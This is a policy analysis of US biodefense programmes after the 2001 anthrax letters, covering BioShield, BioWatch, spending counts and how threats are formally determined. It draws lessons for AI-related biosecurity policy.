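# Acting on bioterrorism warnings: US programmes of the early 2000s and what they imply for AI policy

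## The warnings, the anthrax letters and the programmes that followed

In the decade after 2001 the United States prepared for a biological attack that might kill thousands of people or more, which officials and scientists had warned of since the mid-1990s. In the autumn of 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators. Over the next five years Congress and the administration of President George W. Bush paid for new vaccines and drugs, built laboratories for dangerous microbes, put air samplers in cities and tried to vaccinate health workers against smallpox, which had infected nobody since 1978. No mass-casualty biological attack on the country has followed. The costs and results of those preparations matter again now that forecasters warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could help someone carry out such an attack.

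### The alarms

The common message of the public warnings was that a mass-casualty biological attack was likely or even inevitable, and that the government should act before it came. Their immediate trigger was a chemical attack in March 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had earlier tried to use anthrax, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway and killed 12 people. That July William Patrick, who had once run product development for the US biological weapons programme, told a seminar that the question was "not if terrorists will use biological warfare, but when and where". The phrase caught on. In *Terrorists and biological weapons*, a history of how the idea took hold in Washington, Wright (2006) found it again in a Senate staff statement of March 1996 and in a television interview of February 1998 with Michael Osterholm, then a Minnesota public health official.

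William Cohen, the secretary of defense, gave the most lurid warning. In an op-ed of 26 July 1999 he imagined a plague crossing hemispheres in hours: "Hospitals would become warehouses for the dead and dying." He too held that the only question was when an attack would come, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* (2000). In 1997 he held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could wipe out half of Washington. A group of government experts later judged that estimate 100 times too high, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Experts Assess Risk of ‘New Terrorism’ Threat* (2000).

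President Bill Clinton worded his warning more carefully. In *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (1999), a January interview published in the Public Papers of the Presidents, he told the two New York Times reporters that Americans "probably shouldn't be too worried" in the very near term, but that a terrorist group was "highly likely" to use or threaten a chemical or biological attack within a few years. Because this forecast included threats, some hoaxes may already have literally fulfilled it. The FBI counted 256 cases involving chemical or germ weapons in the first eleven months of 1999, all of them hoaxes. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, said in a January briefing archived by the American Presidency Project that officials knew of no imminent attack but thought attacks were "growing increasingly likely". By then, Clinton was asking Congress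 for more than double what the government had spent on defences against such attacks two years earlier.

Many specialists disagreed. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher formerly at the RAND Corporation, complained in April 1999 that threat assessments built on worst cases could become "a fact-free scaffold of anxieties and arguments". The sceptics pointed to past attempts. Aum Shinrikyo had $1 billion in assets, trained chemists and four years, but could not make a working germ weapon. Wright cites a study of 269 claimed uses of biological agents worldwide in the twentieth century. Terrorist interest, threats or use could be substantiated in only 27, and use or attempted use was found in five. Only one of those five is known to have hurt anybody. In 1984, members of the Rajneeshee cult in Oregon put salmonella on salad bars and made 751 people ill, none of whom died.

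That record is good evidence about ordinary terrorist groups of the past, but weaker evidence about the rare group with better biologists that the people raising the alarm had in mind. In 2007 the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defence think tank, took a third position. It agreed that some people had overstated how easily terrorists could acquire and use these weapons, but its report *Avoiding the Plague* recommended assuming, for planning purposes, that one or more groups would do so in the foreseeable future. Planning on that assumption requires much less evidence than predicting that it will come true.

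Warnings about bioterrorism continued long after 2001. *Bioweapons*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that Bill Frist, the Senate majority leader, called it "the greatest existential threat we have in the world today" and wanted a research effort larger than the Manhattan Project. In December 2008 the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, which Congress had set up, forecast that unless the world acted decisively, terrorists were "more likely than not" to use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. The commission repeated this judgement in *The Clock Is Ticking*. Henry Sokolski, one of its members, criticised the prediction, according to the Arms Control Association. No mass-casualty biological attack took place anywhere before the deadline, but the forecast is hard to judge because it applied only if the world failed to act decisively.

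### The letters of 2001

Investigators recovered four anthrax letters. Two, addressed to the NBC news anchor Tom Brokaw and the editor of the New York Post, were postmarked 18 September 2001, one week after the 11 September attacks. The other two, addressed to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy, were postmarked 9 October. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan et al., 2002) gives the most complete medical account and reports 22 cases. Eleven people had inhalational anthrax, which begins in the lungs, and five of them died. The other eleven had the milder skin form. The FBI later accused a scientist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory.

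Twelve of the 22 patients handled mail for a living. Health officials had not expected this. Before October 2001, they advised giving antibiotics only to people directly exposed to an envelope, and they thought that settled spores were unlikely to become airborne again. High-speed sorting machines probably helped to force spores out of sealed envelopes and into the air at two large postal centres, in New Jersey and at Brentwood in Washington. Some spores travelled further on other people's mail. A 94-year-old woman in Connecticut fell ill, although investigators found no trace of anthrax in her home. A letter to an address four miles from hers had gone through a sorter 15 seconds after one of the envelopes addressed to the senators.

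The delay at the Brentwood postal facility did lasting damage. Daschle's staff opened their letter on 15 October and began antibiotics promptly. Officials closed the Hart Senate Office Building the next day, but the Postal Service kept Brentwood open until 21 October. Two of its workers died, one that day and one the next, according to *Reopening the Brentwood Postal Facility*, testimony from GAO, the audit agency of Congress. Government Executive's *After 9/11, anthrax attacks seemed too natural* (2011) says the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, had to explain why mostly white congressional staff had received drugs that mostly black postal workers had not.

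The disruption was enormous for an attack that killed five people. About 32,000 people started antibiotics, and doctors advised some 10,300 of them to continue for 60 days. Laboratories tested more than 120,000 specimens, most of them environmental samples. The Hart building stayed shut for about three months and Brentwood for more than two years. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that the Postal Service expected to lose $2 billion in revenue in a single year as people sent less mail. Estimates of the clean-up cost differ. The FBI estimated $1 billion, while researchers at Concordia University in Montreal estimated $320 million for decontamination, according to Security Magazine's *White Powder Threats Continue to Today*. The two totals may well cover different things, and neither includes the Postal Service's lost revenue.

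Both camps could find support in the letters. A biological attack had come, as Patrick had predicted, and a few envelopes had closed a Senate building. But thousands fewer people died than in Cohen's scenario, and ordinary antibiotics worked against the strain. Jernigan and colleagues concluded that early treatment had almost certainly prevented illness among the Senate staff.

### Agents, drugs and laboratories

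Anthrax and smallpox headed the government's lists of feared agents for almost opposite reasons. Anthrax bacteria form spores that survive for long periods and can float as a fine powder. Inhaling them is often fatal, but patients do not infect other people. An anthrax attack therefore harms the people who breathe in the spores, and a health department that reacts within days can protect many of them with antibiotics.

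Smallpox spreads from person to person and killed about three in ten of those it infected. Vaccination had eradicated it by 1980, and the United States had ended routine vaccination in 1972, so by 2001 most younger Americans had no immunity. Only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially still held the virus. The fear was that some of the large Soviet weapons stock had gone missing. Symptoms take a week or more to appear, so an infected person could fly anywhere before falling ill. A paper from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund listed both that delay and the contagion among the advantages of such agents to a terrorist. Clinton had also contrasted biological with chemical weapons in his interview, saying that a chemical attack would be horrible "but it would be finite".

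A medical countermeasure is a vaccine, drug, antitoxin or diagnostic test meant for use against a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. Companies have little reason to develop one for a disease that almost nobody catches. Clinton explained that the government had to pay because "there's no market for it, and I hope there never will be". The Strategic National Stockpile is the federal store of these products and of general emergency supplies. It began in 1999 as the National Pharmaceutical Stockpile, and officials first drew on it in September 2001, when they authorised shipments of 50 tons of supplies, according to the National Academies.

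Two further terms concern the microbes themselves. A select agent is a pathogen or toxin whose possession and transfer US law regulates because someone could use it as a weapon. Laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels (BSL):

- BSL-1 is for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill.
- BSL-2 is for those that cause disease but pose a moderate risk, such as salmonella.
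- BSL-3 is for microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled. Air flows inward, and staff handle open cultures inside ventilated cabinets.
- BSL-4 is for the most dangerous, such as Ebola virus, often with no vaccine or treatment. Staff wear suits with their own air supply or work through gloves fixed into gas-tight cabinets.

A high-containment laboratory is one at BSL-3 or BSL-4.

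### The response, 2002 to 2006

Civilian biodefense was already growing before the letters arrived. What changed afterwards was the pace, and the number of agencies with a part in it. The main steps were these:

- June 2002: Bush signed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act. It provided grants for state and hospital preparedness, wrote the stockpile into law and required laboratories to register the select agents they held.
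- December 2002: Bush announced a smallpox plan. The armed forces would vaccinate troops, and civilian health and emergency workers could volunteer for the vaccine.
- January 2003: Bush announced BioWatch, a network of air samplers in large cities. Technicians collect the filters and test them for a handful of agents, so a positive result comes hours or more after a release. In the same State of the Union address he called for Project BioShield.
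- July 2004: Bush signed the Project BioShield Act, which set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy countermeasures. It offered companies a guaranteed government customer, and it also let regulators permit the use of unapproved products in an emergency.
- December 2006: Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to fund late-stage development, the expensive stretch between a promising compound and a product that BioShield could buy. BARDA also runs the BioShield contracts.

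Research grew alongside these laws. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the main federal funder in the field, received several times more for bioterrorism work in 2003 than in 2002. Stanley Falkow, a Stanford microbiologist, told Miller in *Bioterrorism Research* that "there's really been no coordination". The growth in research led to much of the new laboratory construction.

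### Judging the response

Most judgements of these programmes depend on how serious people think the threat was. Gottron and Shea (2010), in *Federal Efforts to Address the Threat of Bioterrorism*, observed that experts who rate the danger low tend to conclude that the government has done too much, while those who rate it high want more. That disagreement is hard to resolve because nobody can settle how likely an attack was in 2002. It is easier to find out what the government bought in response to the warnings, whom the programmes hurt, and what use they were when no attack came. The answers do not depend on whether the warnings were well reasoned, since a warning of either kind may lead to a useful vaccine or to a contract that produces nothing.

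The absence of an attack cannot by itself show whether the defences worked or the threat was small. Clinton saw this in 1999, when he said he would be elated if critics could say twenty years later, "Oh, see, Clinton was a kook; nothing happened." He added that the government's own efforts would deserve much of the credit. That may be so, but a critic could take the same twenty years without an attack as proof that there was little to defend against.

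The usable evidence is more piecemeal, and each kind can mislead. Budget totals depend heavily on how biodefense is defined, and they measure effort rather than protection. Auditors look for faults, so they write little about offices that run well. A contract shows what a company promised to deliver but not whether the product would save an infected patient, and for anthrax or smallpox researchers cannot ethically run the trial needed to find out. Laboratory accident counts rise when staff report more faithfully, even if the work is no more dangerous.

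Decision models have a different weakness. A model of smallpox vaccination needs a probability of attack, which nobody knew, so its recommendation can depend on the number the modellers chose. Safety surveillance after vaccination counted real patients, but some people fall ill by coincidence soon after any vaccine, and doctors look harder for a side effect they have heard about. Counts of scientific papers show which topics researchers worked on but give little evidence of what they would have discovered otherwise. Later outbreaks are the closest thing to a field test of the stockpile and the new agencies, but those diseases were natural, and planners had bought mainly for anthrax and smallpox.

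## What the budgets show

Federal spending on biodefense nearly quadrupled in one year, from $1.3 billion in fiscal year (FY) 2001 to $5.0 billion in FY2002, according to *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007), a count by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research and advocacy group. FY2002 began on 1 October 2001, a few days before the first anthrax death. The total reached $7.2 billion in FY2004 and peaked at $9.5 billion in FY2005.

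The peak overstates how much agencies were doing that year, because it includes about $2.5 billion for Project BioShield. That money was an advance appropriation, which Congress provides years before it becomes available to spend. Excluding BioShield, annual spending stayed at roughly $6.5 billion from FY2004 onwards, so the increase outlasted the emergency.

### Two counts of the same spending

The other main series began in 2004 under the title "Billions for Biodefense". Its first article counted about $14.5 billion of civilian funding through FY2004, while the Center's figures for the same four years add up to $19.1 billion. Both groups worked mostly from published agency budget documents but disagreed about what to include in the total.

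The Center included the armed forces' biological defences, such as protective equipment for troops, and the money the Postal Service received after the anthrax letters. The civilian series left out the Postal Service and any military programme without a civilian use. Its tenth article, Sell and Watson, in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, contains revised figures that can be set beside the Center's for FY2001 to FY2005, in billions of dollars:

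| Department | Military and civilian count | Civilian count |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | 15.2 | 14.9 |
| Defense | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Homeland Security, with BioShield | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Postal Service | 1.3 | left out |
| All others | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Total | 28.6 | 24.4 |

The Defense and Postal Service rows account for almost the whole gap. The two groups' figures for everything else are close, which is some reason to trust both. By either group's count, more than half the money went to Health and Human Services (HHS), which contains the CDC and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its biodefense budget rose from $324 million in FY2001 to almost $3 billion in FY2002.

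Both groups also left out money meant only for pandemic influenza. The Center listed nearly $8 billion of it in a separate table and acknowledged that this spending would also help against a biological attack. When the Center could not separate biological work from chemical or nuclear work in a mainly biological programme, it generally counted the whole programme.

Small changes in method could change a year's total substantially. The Federation of American Scientists' *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007* reported the Center's earlier finding that the administration had proposed $8 billion for FY2007. A year later, the Center's estimate for FY2007 was $6.2 billion. The Center had excluded some chemical and radiological work at the Pentagon and had moved BioShield money to a different year after the government cancelled a large contract. CSBA, counting separately, estimated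 about $8 billion for FY2007, which was some 330% above the level before September 2001, after inflation.

Homeland Security's accounts were the least reliable. Congress appropriated $285 million for the department's biological countermeasures work in FY2004, but one departmental document listed $471 million for it and another listed $179 million. The House appropriations committee complained that a budget should rest on planning "rather than simply being cobbled together", and Congress withheld $110 million from the department's research directorate until it explained its spending.

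### The small share for prevention

Very little of the money went towards stopping people from getting biological weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted $874 million for prevention from FY2001 to FY2008, including the amount requested for FY2008, or 1.8% of the $48.3 billion total. About 90% of the prevention money paid for work mainly in the former Soviet Union, such as making laboratories more secure and finding civilian research for former weapons scientists. Most of the rest paid for export controls and for regulating select agents.

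Prevention funding grew from $40 million in FY2001 to $122 million in FY2007, but the rest of the budget grew faster, so prevention's share fell from 3% to 2%. The Center's next edition, *Fiscal Year 2009 Federal Funding for Bioweapons Prevention and Defense* (2008), reported that prevention funding had more than doubled since FY2007.

The Center wanted more spent on prevention, and its figures suggest that the government had other priorities. The figures alone do not show that the balance was wrong, because checking export licences is far cheaper than making vaccines, so a sensible prevention programme might still take a small share of the budget. The Center's tables also leave out the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies, although finding a plotter before an attack is a form of prevention.

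### How much the alarm cost

Sell and Watson counted $78.8 billion of civilian biodefense funding from FY2001 to FY2014, including the amount requested for FY2014. Most of the money also had other purposes, so the total is not simply the cost of responding to the bioterrorism warnings.

They divided programmes into two groups. Purely biodefense programmes, such as BioWatch and anthrax vaccine research, deal only with deliberate biological threats to civilians. Programmes in the other group have at least one major element aimed at biodefense but also serve a wider purpose. Hospital preparedness grants are an example, because a hospital that can take in a sudden rush of patients is also useful after an earthquake. Purely biodefense programmes received $13.9 billion over the fourteen years, or 18% of the total, though in most years after FY2005 their share was nearer a tenth. For FY2013 the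 administration requested $574 million for them out of $5.54 billion, according to an article by Franco and Sell that the Virtual Biosecurity Center excerpted.

A third approach is to count only the increase. If spending had stayed at the Center's FY2001 level, the government would have spent about $32 billion less from FY2002 to FY2007. The three measures cover different periods, so annual averages are the fairest comparison:

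- All civilian biodefense funding: about $5.6 billion a year.
- Purely biodefense programmes: about $1 billion a year.
- The increase over FY2001, with military programmes included: about $5.4 billion a year.

The increase is probably the best estimate of the spending that the letters and the warnings together caused, though FY2001 is an imperfect baseline because the warnings of the 1990s had already pushed spending up. The increase is a poor measure of what the country lost when no attack came, because much of the new money had co-benefits, meaning benefits that don't depend on an attack happening. The purely biodefense figure, which includes about $5.8 billion for BioShield, is closer to that loss.

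Even so, $13.9 billion is hard to defend as an exact figure, because it leaves out the Strategic National Stockpile, which received $7.0 billion and which Sell and Watson placed among the programmes with several purposes. The stockpile held a lot of material that was useful only against a few agents. In 2008, for instance, the government bought $405 million of anthrax vaccine with CDC money rather than BioShield money, and that purchase does not appear in the purely biodefense total.

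There is a bigger doubt about how to classify research. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) received $17.2 billion for biodefense and emerging diseases. Sell and Watson put all of it in the wider group because it also paid for basic work on infection and immunity. Counting it as purely biodefense, on the view that the research was too narrow to help against other diseases, would raise the purely biodefense share from 18% to about 40%. The division depends on what programmes were meant to do, and budget documents don't show whether, for example, a hospital's anthrax drill helped it in an influenza season.

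The total of $78.8 billion is probably a little too high. For several years BARDA took its budget from the BioShield fund, and Sell and Watson appear to have counted more than $1 billion of that money twice. Other writers have since repeated the total without saying what it covers. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*, an academic article, describes some $79 billion as investment in "civilian biodefense research", but NIH received only $18.5 billion of it, and another $10.3 billion went to state and local health departments for emergency preparedness.

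The alarm's costs and benefits have to be counted under the same definition. The full $78.8 billion includes the hospital grants and the immunology, so a critic who uses that figure should also credit the alarm with whatever they achieved, and a defender who cites those achievements cannot then put the cost at only $13.9 billion. The more broadly useful programmes did not do especially well in later budgets either. The FY2014 request was 30% below the FY2002 level for state and local preparedness and 46% below the FY2006 level for hospital preparedness.

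### BioWatch

BioWatch, the network of air samplers in large cities, is the clearest example of a purely biodefense programme that officials found hard to evaluate and harder to end. It is meant to detect a release of germs before patients reach hospital, and for anthrax a day's warning might save many lives.

Sell and Watson counted $747 million for BioWatch from FY2007 to FY2014. The Center had found another $241 million for FY2004 and FY2005 but no figure for FY2006, so the programme cost at least $988 million through FY2014.

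Results take 12 to 36 hours, and the system can recognise only five to eight agents, according to a Sky News Arabia summary of a New York Times article marking 25 years since the letters. The system would miss a release of any other microbe.

False positives are a further difficulty because attacks are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the laboratories wrongly reported a dangerous agent once in every 10,000 daily tests of a city. Testing 32 metropolitan areas every day would then produce roughly one false alarm a year, while there have been no real attacks in more than two decades. A health official who received a positive result would have good reason to doubt it, and might wait for confirmation before handing out antibiotics to a whole city, which would use up some of the time the samplers were supposed to save.

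The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to fix the delay with a new version of BioWatch, Generation 3, which was to collect and analyse samples automatically. The administration requested no money for it in the FY2014 budget, and the project ended in 2014. A second attempt, Biodefense in the 21st Century, also stalled. Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold* reported that the department's head of management had ordered a pause until officials assessed what the technology could do.

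Al Mauroni, who worked on countering weapons of mass destruction at the Pentagon in 2001, gives a plausible explanation for the stalemate in *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?* (2026). He writes that the original samplers came from two nuclear weapons laboratories and that officials had "thrown together" the system to meet the perceived threat. A defence contractor later offered a better version, but it cost more and the department could not test it properly. Congress would not pay for improvements, and GAO published several reviews. Nobody wanted to shut the system down either, because whoever did so would take the blame if there was later an attack that it might have detected.

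One incentive to keep funding BioWatch has little to do with whether it works. Ending a useless detector saves a modest sum that few people notice, but ending a useful one could ruin an official's career, so an official might reasonably keep funding it in either case. The years without an attack can't show whether BioWatch is useful.

Supporters claim some side benefits. An opinion article in The Hill says that in Seattle the committees overseeing BioWatch were the only place where public health and public safety leaders met regularly, and it credits that group with the first detection of COVID-19 in the United States. This is one supporter's account of what local officials said. If it is right, the benefit came from the meetings, which a city could hold without buying air samplers.

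BioWatch is still running. DHS's *CWMD 2025 Statistics* states that it operated around the clock in 32 metropolitan areas in 2025. The department adds that early warning combined with a rapid public health response would save lives. That is probably true, but much depends on whether the response is rapid.

### Spending in FY2026 and FY2027

A later article in the civilian series put purely biodefense programmes at $1.64 billion in the FY2017 request, about twice the figure for FY2014. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018) urged the White House to submit a single biodefense budget with a five-year plan. Nobody seems to have published a count for FY2026 or FY2027 comparable with the two older series, so the evidence for those years comes from separate departments.

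Congress broke up the Homeland Security office that ran BioWatch and also dealt with nuclear and chemical threats. The office had $409 million in FY2025. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* lists where its parts went in FY2026, and together they received about $370 million. One part, an $84 million Biological Support Program, moved to the Federal Emergency Management Agency and probably includes BioWatch, given its size.

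For FY2027 the administration instead proposed putting most of the work in a new office inside the federal cybersecurity agency. AFCEA, an association for the defence technology industry, reported that this plan would continue to fund BioWatch. The programme has already continued after its parent office was abolished.

According to FedScoop's *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026), officials in the department's research directorate said in September that they would hire staff and might add test sites in Austin, Miami and Seattle, but did not say how much they would spend. The administration's FY2027 request for the directorate, however, was $77 million below its FY2026 budget, although most of the difference seems to come from work that the directorate had inherited from the abolished office and would now pass on.

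NIAID was likely to give biodefence and pandemic preparedness lower priority, according to a Nature report relayed by Van Beusekom (2026) in *NIAID Staffers Ordered to Remove Biodefense, Pandemic Preparedness Language on Website*. About a third of the institute's $6.6 billion budget supported work on dangerous pathogens, emerging diseases, and chemical and radiation threats. Removing the terms from the website would make later spending harder to count, even though it cuts no grants, because the older series relied on how agencies described their own programmes. Even an enacted budget may not settle how much research is funded. HHS had its funding for the rest of FY2026 by February, but KFF Health News' *CDC Ordered To Revoke $602M In 'Woke' Health Funds From Blue States* (2026) noted that lawmakers doubted whether the administration would spend it as directed.

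### Whether the money made anyone safer

CSBA thought the rush of money after 2001 had come with significant waste, but still recommended spending another $1 billion to $5 billion a year, mainly on drugs and vaccines. These opinions are compatible because a government can waste part of a budget that is too small for its purpose. The size of a budget doesn't show whether any of it was wasted.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wanted White House budget examiners to assess the results of biodefense programmes as well as their budget requests. That would have been an improvement, but the result that matters for most of these programmes is hard to measure, because it is how many people would survive an attack that has never happened. Spending doesn't measure it either, since BioWatch would have cost the same whether its samplers could detect every release of anthrax or none. Mauroni (2026),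 in *Twenty-Five Years After Amerithrax*, says only that the country may be better prepared, "but it's not clear how much".

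## How the government decides that an agent is a threat worth buying against

Before Project BioShield could buy a drug or vaccine, the secretary of homeland security had to issue a material threat determination, a formal finding that the agent the product worked against was a danger to the nation. This step comes after officials rank possible weapons and before the government signs a contract. Homeland Security works out what terrorists might do, and HHS works out how many people would fall ill and what to buy for them. The Special Reserve Fund pays for the purchases.

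### Ranking the agents

The Department of Homeland Security compares agents in its terrorism risk assessments. GAO's *National Preparedness* (2011) describes the method. Software runs through millions of hypothetical attacks with varying likelihoods and consequences. Analysts estimate likelihood by combining intelligence on what terrorists would probably attempt with a judgement of how vulnerable American cities are. The assessments rank agents relative to one another, so some agent always comes first, even if terrorists are unlikely to use any of them.

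The department issued biological rankings in 2006, 2008 and 2010. In 2008 it also issued the first ranking to combine biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear agents. An official web page, *Department of Homeland Security (DHS)*, describes this combined ranking as the first step in the BioShield process.

Officials can't have used the threat rankings to choose their early purchases, because the rankings came later, though they may well have supported the same choices. HHS signed its first BioShield contract, for anthrax vaccine, in November 2004, and by the end of 2007 it had also ordered products against smallpox and botulism. The Congressional Research Service calculated in *The Project BioShield Act* (2014) that products against those three threats accounted for about 90% of the $3.3 billion that HHS had committed.

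In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), the National Research Council advised the department not to base decisions on the 2006 ranking until it had corrected the ranking's flaws. The council objected, among other things, that the model treated terrorists' choices as chance events, like equipment failures. But attackers who learn that a country has stockpiled anthrax vaccine may choose another agent, which would make the original odds wrong.

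### The attack scenario

For the top-ranked agents, Homeland Security prepares a material threat assessment, which estimates how many people a plausible, high-consequence attack would expose. Intelligence officials describe an attack that terrorists might carry out if they wanted to cause as many casualties as possible. Modellers then consider how the attackers would obtain and produce the agent, how much they would release, how well it would spread and what the weather would be. From this, they estimate how many people would be exposed at each of several doses.

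The department had completed 17 of these assessments by 2011, and all of them are classified. The public therefore doesn't know how many people inhale spores in the anthrax scenario, though the number is presumably far higher than the number exposed by the 2001 letters.

At this point, the process stops accounting for how likely an attack is, beyond requiring that the scenario be plausible. In its comments on GAO's audit, HHS objected to the word "risk" because a material threat assessment lacks "an assessment of the probability or likelihood of a particular agent being used". GAO accepted the point about probability but kept its broader use of the word. An attack with a one in five chance of happening and one with a one in 5,000 chance might both count as plausible, and the difference in likelihood would not change the estimated number of people exposed.

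### The legal finding

The secretary of homeland security must then decide which agents "present a material threat against the United States population sufficient to affect national security", under the BioShield Act, *Public Law 108–276* (2004). The law sets no minimum number of deaths or minimum probability. The current U.S. Code has the same wording.

By 2011 the department had found that 14 of the 17 agents it had assessed met the test. The Congressional Research Service listed the agents as of January 2014:

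- Bacteria and toxins: anthrax, multidrug-resistant anthrax, botulinum toxin, glanders, melioidosis, plague, tularemia and typhus.
- Viruses: smallpox, Ebola, Marburg and Junin, which causes a hemorrhagic fever.
- Chemicals: volatile nerve agents and three forms of cyanide.
- Radiological and nuclear agents.

The chemicals are the only entries not on GAO's 2011 list. The two departments must now send Congress all current determinations by 15 March each year.

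A determination allows the government to buy a product but does not oblige it to. By 2014 HHS had bought nothing through BioShield specifically for plague, tularemia or Ebola. There may have been good reasons for this. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a product already on the market may deal with a threat, or a new one may cost too much or be too hard to distribute in an emergency.

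### From casualties to doses

HHS takes the number of people exposed and estimates how many would fall ill, go to hospital or die. For anthrax, it has to estimate how many spores cause an infection and how soon symptoms appear. HHS also models the response, including how long officials would take to notice an attack and distribute medicine. These assumptions can change what the government needs to buy. If health departments hand out antibiotics slowly, for example, more patients will be seriously ill before they get them and will need other treatment.

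HHS had issued 19 of these modelling reports by 2011. Four were about anthrax, and every other disease or agent on the list had one. The anthrax reports also covered the cost and effectiveness of countermeasures and different ways of using the vaccine, so HHS did consider value for money, at least for the agent on which it spent most.

Working groups from several departments turn the casualty estimates into requirements for particular products. Before HHS buys one, its secretary must consider three things:

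- how much of the product the stockpile needs;
- whether companies can make and deliver enough of it within ten years (eight under the original act);
- whether it lacks a significant commercial market.

The government does not consider the likelihood of an attack when it decides whether an agent is a threat worth buying against. Its first order for anthrax was for 75 million doses of a new vaccine, which never arrived. The attack scenario behind the order is classified, so outsiders cannot easily check whether that was a sensible number.

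### Approval and contract

Under the 2004 act, the two secretaries had to send the president a joint recommendation for each purchase, and HHS could use the fund only if the president approved. In practice the decision could go to the director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office.

Under the current U.S. Code, purchases no longer need the president's approval. HHS decides and notifies four congressional committees. The president must still approve any announcement that the departments will buy a product that nobody has yet developed. Congress probably dropped the requirement for purchases in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which has a section called "Streamlining Project BioShield procurement". The change should save time, but it also removes a check by an office outside the two departments that have made the case for buying.

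BARDA can then sign a contract up to ten years before delivery, and regulators need not have approved the product.

### Does the missing probability matter?

Suppose a drug stockpile costs $1 billion and would save 50,000 lives in a given attack. If there is a 10% chance of that attack while the drug remains usable, the government can expect to save 5,000 lives, at $200,000 each. If the chance is one in 10,000, it can expect to save five lives, at $200 million each. Most people would think the first purchase a bargain and the second a waste, but the exposure estimate, the casualty model and the number of doses required would be the same in both cases.

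Likelihood affects the ranking, so it can influence which agents the department assesses. But a relative ranking cannot separate these two cases, because anthrax could rank first in both.

Defenders of the process can reply that nobody knows the probability. Groups that want a biological weapon have good reason to hide their plans, so intelligence about their intentions is thin. GAO acknowledged that analysts have to model areas of "great uncertainty", including whether an adversary could acquire an agent, make a weapon from it and spread it. If officials had to supply a probability, they might guess, and later readers might mistake the guess for a measurement.

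The other argument for the process is that drugs take a long time to develop. If intelligence agencies discovered a plot next month, a company could not design, test and manufacture a new antitoxin in time. The government therefore has to choose products long before it has good evidence about a particular attacker. A law that made it wait for such evidence would in effect prevent it from preparing.

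I think the second argument is stronger than the first.

 

Long development times are a good reason to start work on a product early, but they are less useful for deciding how many doses to store. The choice between enough for 100,000 people and enough for 25 million may depend heavily on how likely an attack is. Officials who are uncertain about that could still work out a break-even probability, the chance of an attack above which a precaution is expected to do more good than harm. In the example, a government willing to spend $10 million to save a life should buy the drug if the chance of the attack is above one in 500. People who disagree about the threat could then argue about whether the real chance is higher or lower than that.

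### No expiry date

The law requires Homeland Security to assess threats "on an ongoing basis", but determinations do not expire, and the department has no deadline for reviewing old ones. All 14 determinations on GAO's 2011 list were still on the Congressional Research Service's list in January 2014.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can reassess an agent it has already declared a threat. In 2010 it began a smallpox assessment at HHS's request, and the work was still unfinished in May 2011. This was probably a reassessment, because HHS had been buying smallpox vaccine through BioShield since 2007 and GAO already counted smallpox among the declared threats.

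The WMD Prevention and Preparedness Act, a bill introduced in February 2014, would have made such reviews compulsory by requiring Homeland Security to check whether each agent it had declared a material threat still was one. If the department decided that an agent no longer qualified, some products would have lost their eligibility for BioShield money. The current U.S. Code contains no such requirement.

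Officials have reasons to keep old determinations in place. Withdrawing one could destroy the market for a product that a company has spent years developing, which might make other companies hesitate to develop their own. Since 2013 a determination has also let HHS authorise the emergency use of unapproved products against an agent without separately declaring an emergency. Removing an agent from the list also carries the same risk of blame as shutting down BioWatch.

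These are better arguments for giving companies plenty of notice than for never reviewing a determination. The question recurs because vaccines and drugs expire. HHS has already used BioShield contracts to replace old anthrax and smallpox vaccine, and each replacement relies on the original finding that the agent is a threat.

A 2019 law requires HHS to review the contents of the Strategic National Stockpile every year. For each new or replacement product, HHS must report the expected lifetime cost and whether another way of addressing the threat would make better use of the stockpile's resources. The review could reveal a poor purchase, but it doesn't require Homeland Security to reconsider whether the agent still belongs on the list.

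### What the auditors found

In 2011, GAO audited how the two departments worked together and found that neither had written procedures for its assessments. Homeland Security had consulted other agencies in at least four different ways on its 17 material threat assessments. For most, it discussed the scenario with HHS beforehand, and for some it also held workshops, but for one it did neither. Officials told the auditors that cooperation had depended on personal relationships.

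This mattered to HHS because it had to base its purchases on scenarios it had little part in designing. Its officials said they had generally been left out of the main decisions. In 2008 they refused to sign a draft agreement on material threat statements, partly because they wanted more say over the assumptions and data. HHS defended its own lack of written procedures by saying that its methods were still improving and that each agent was different. GAO replied that written procedures could allow for both.

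GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) looked at whether Homeland Security used its own work. The department had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 risk assessments since 2004. GAO compared them with the department's 12 plans for responding to an attack:

- Two plans drew directly on the assessments.
- Seven drew on them indirectly, according to officials, who could not document it.
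- Three did not use them, and for two of those three, officials said they had not known that the assessments existed.

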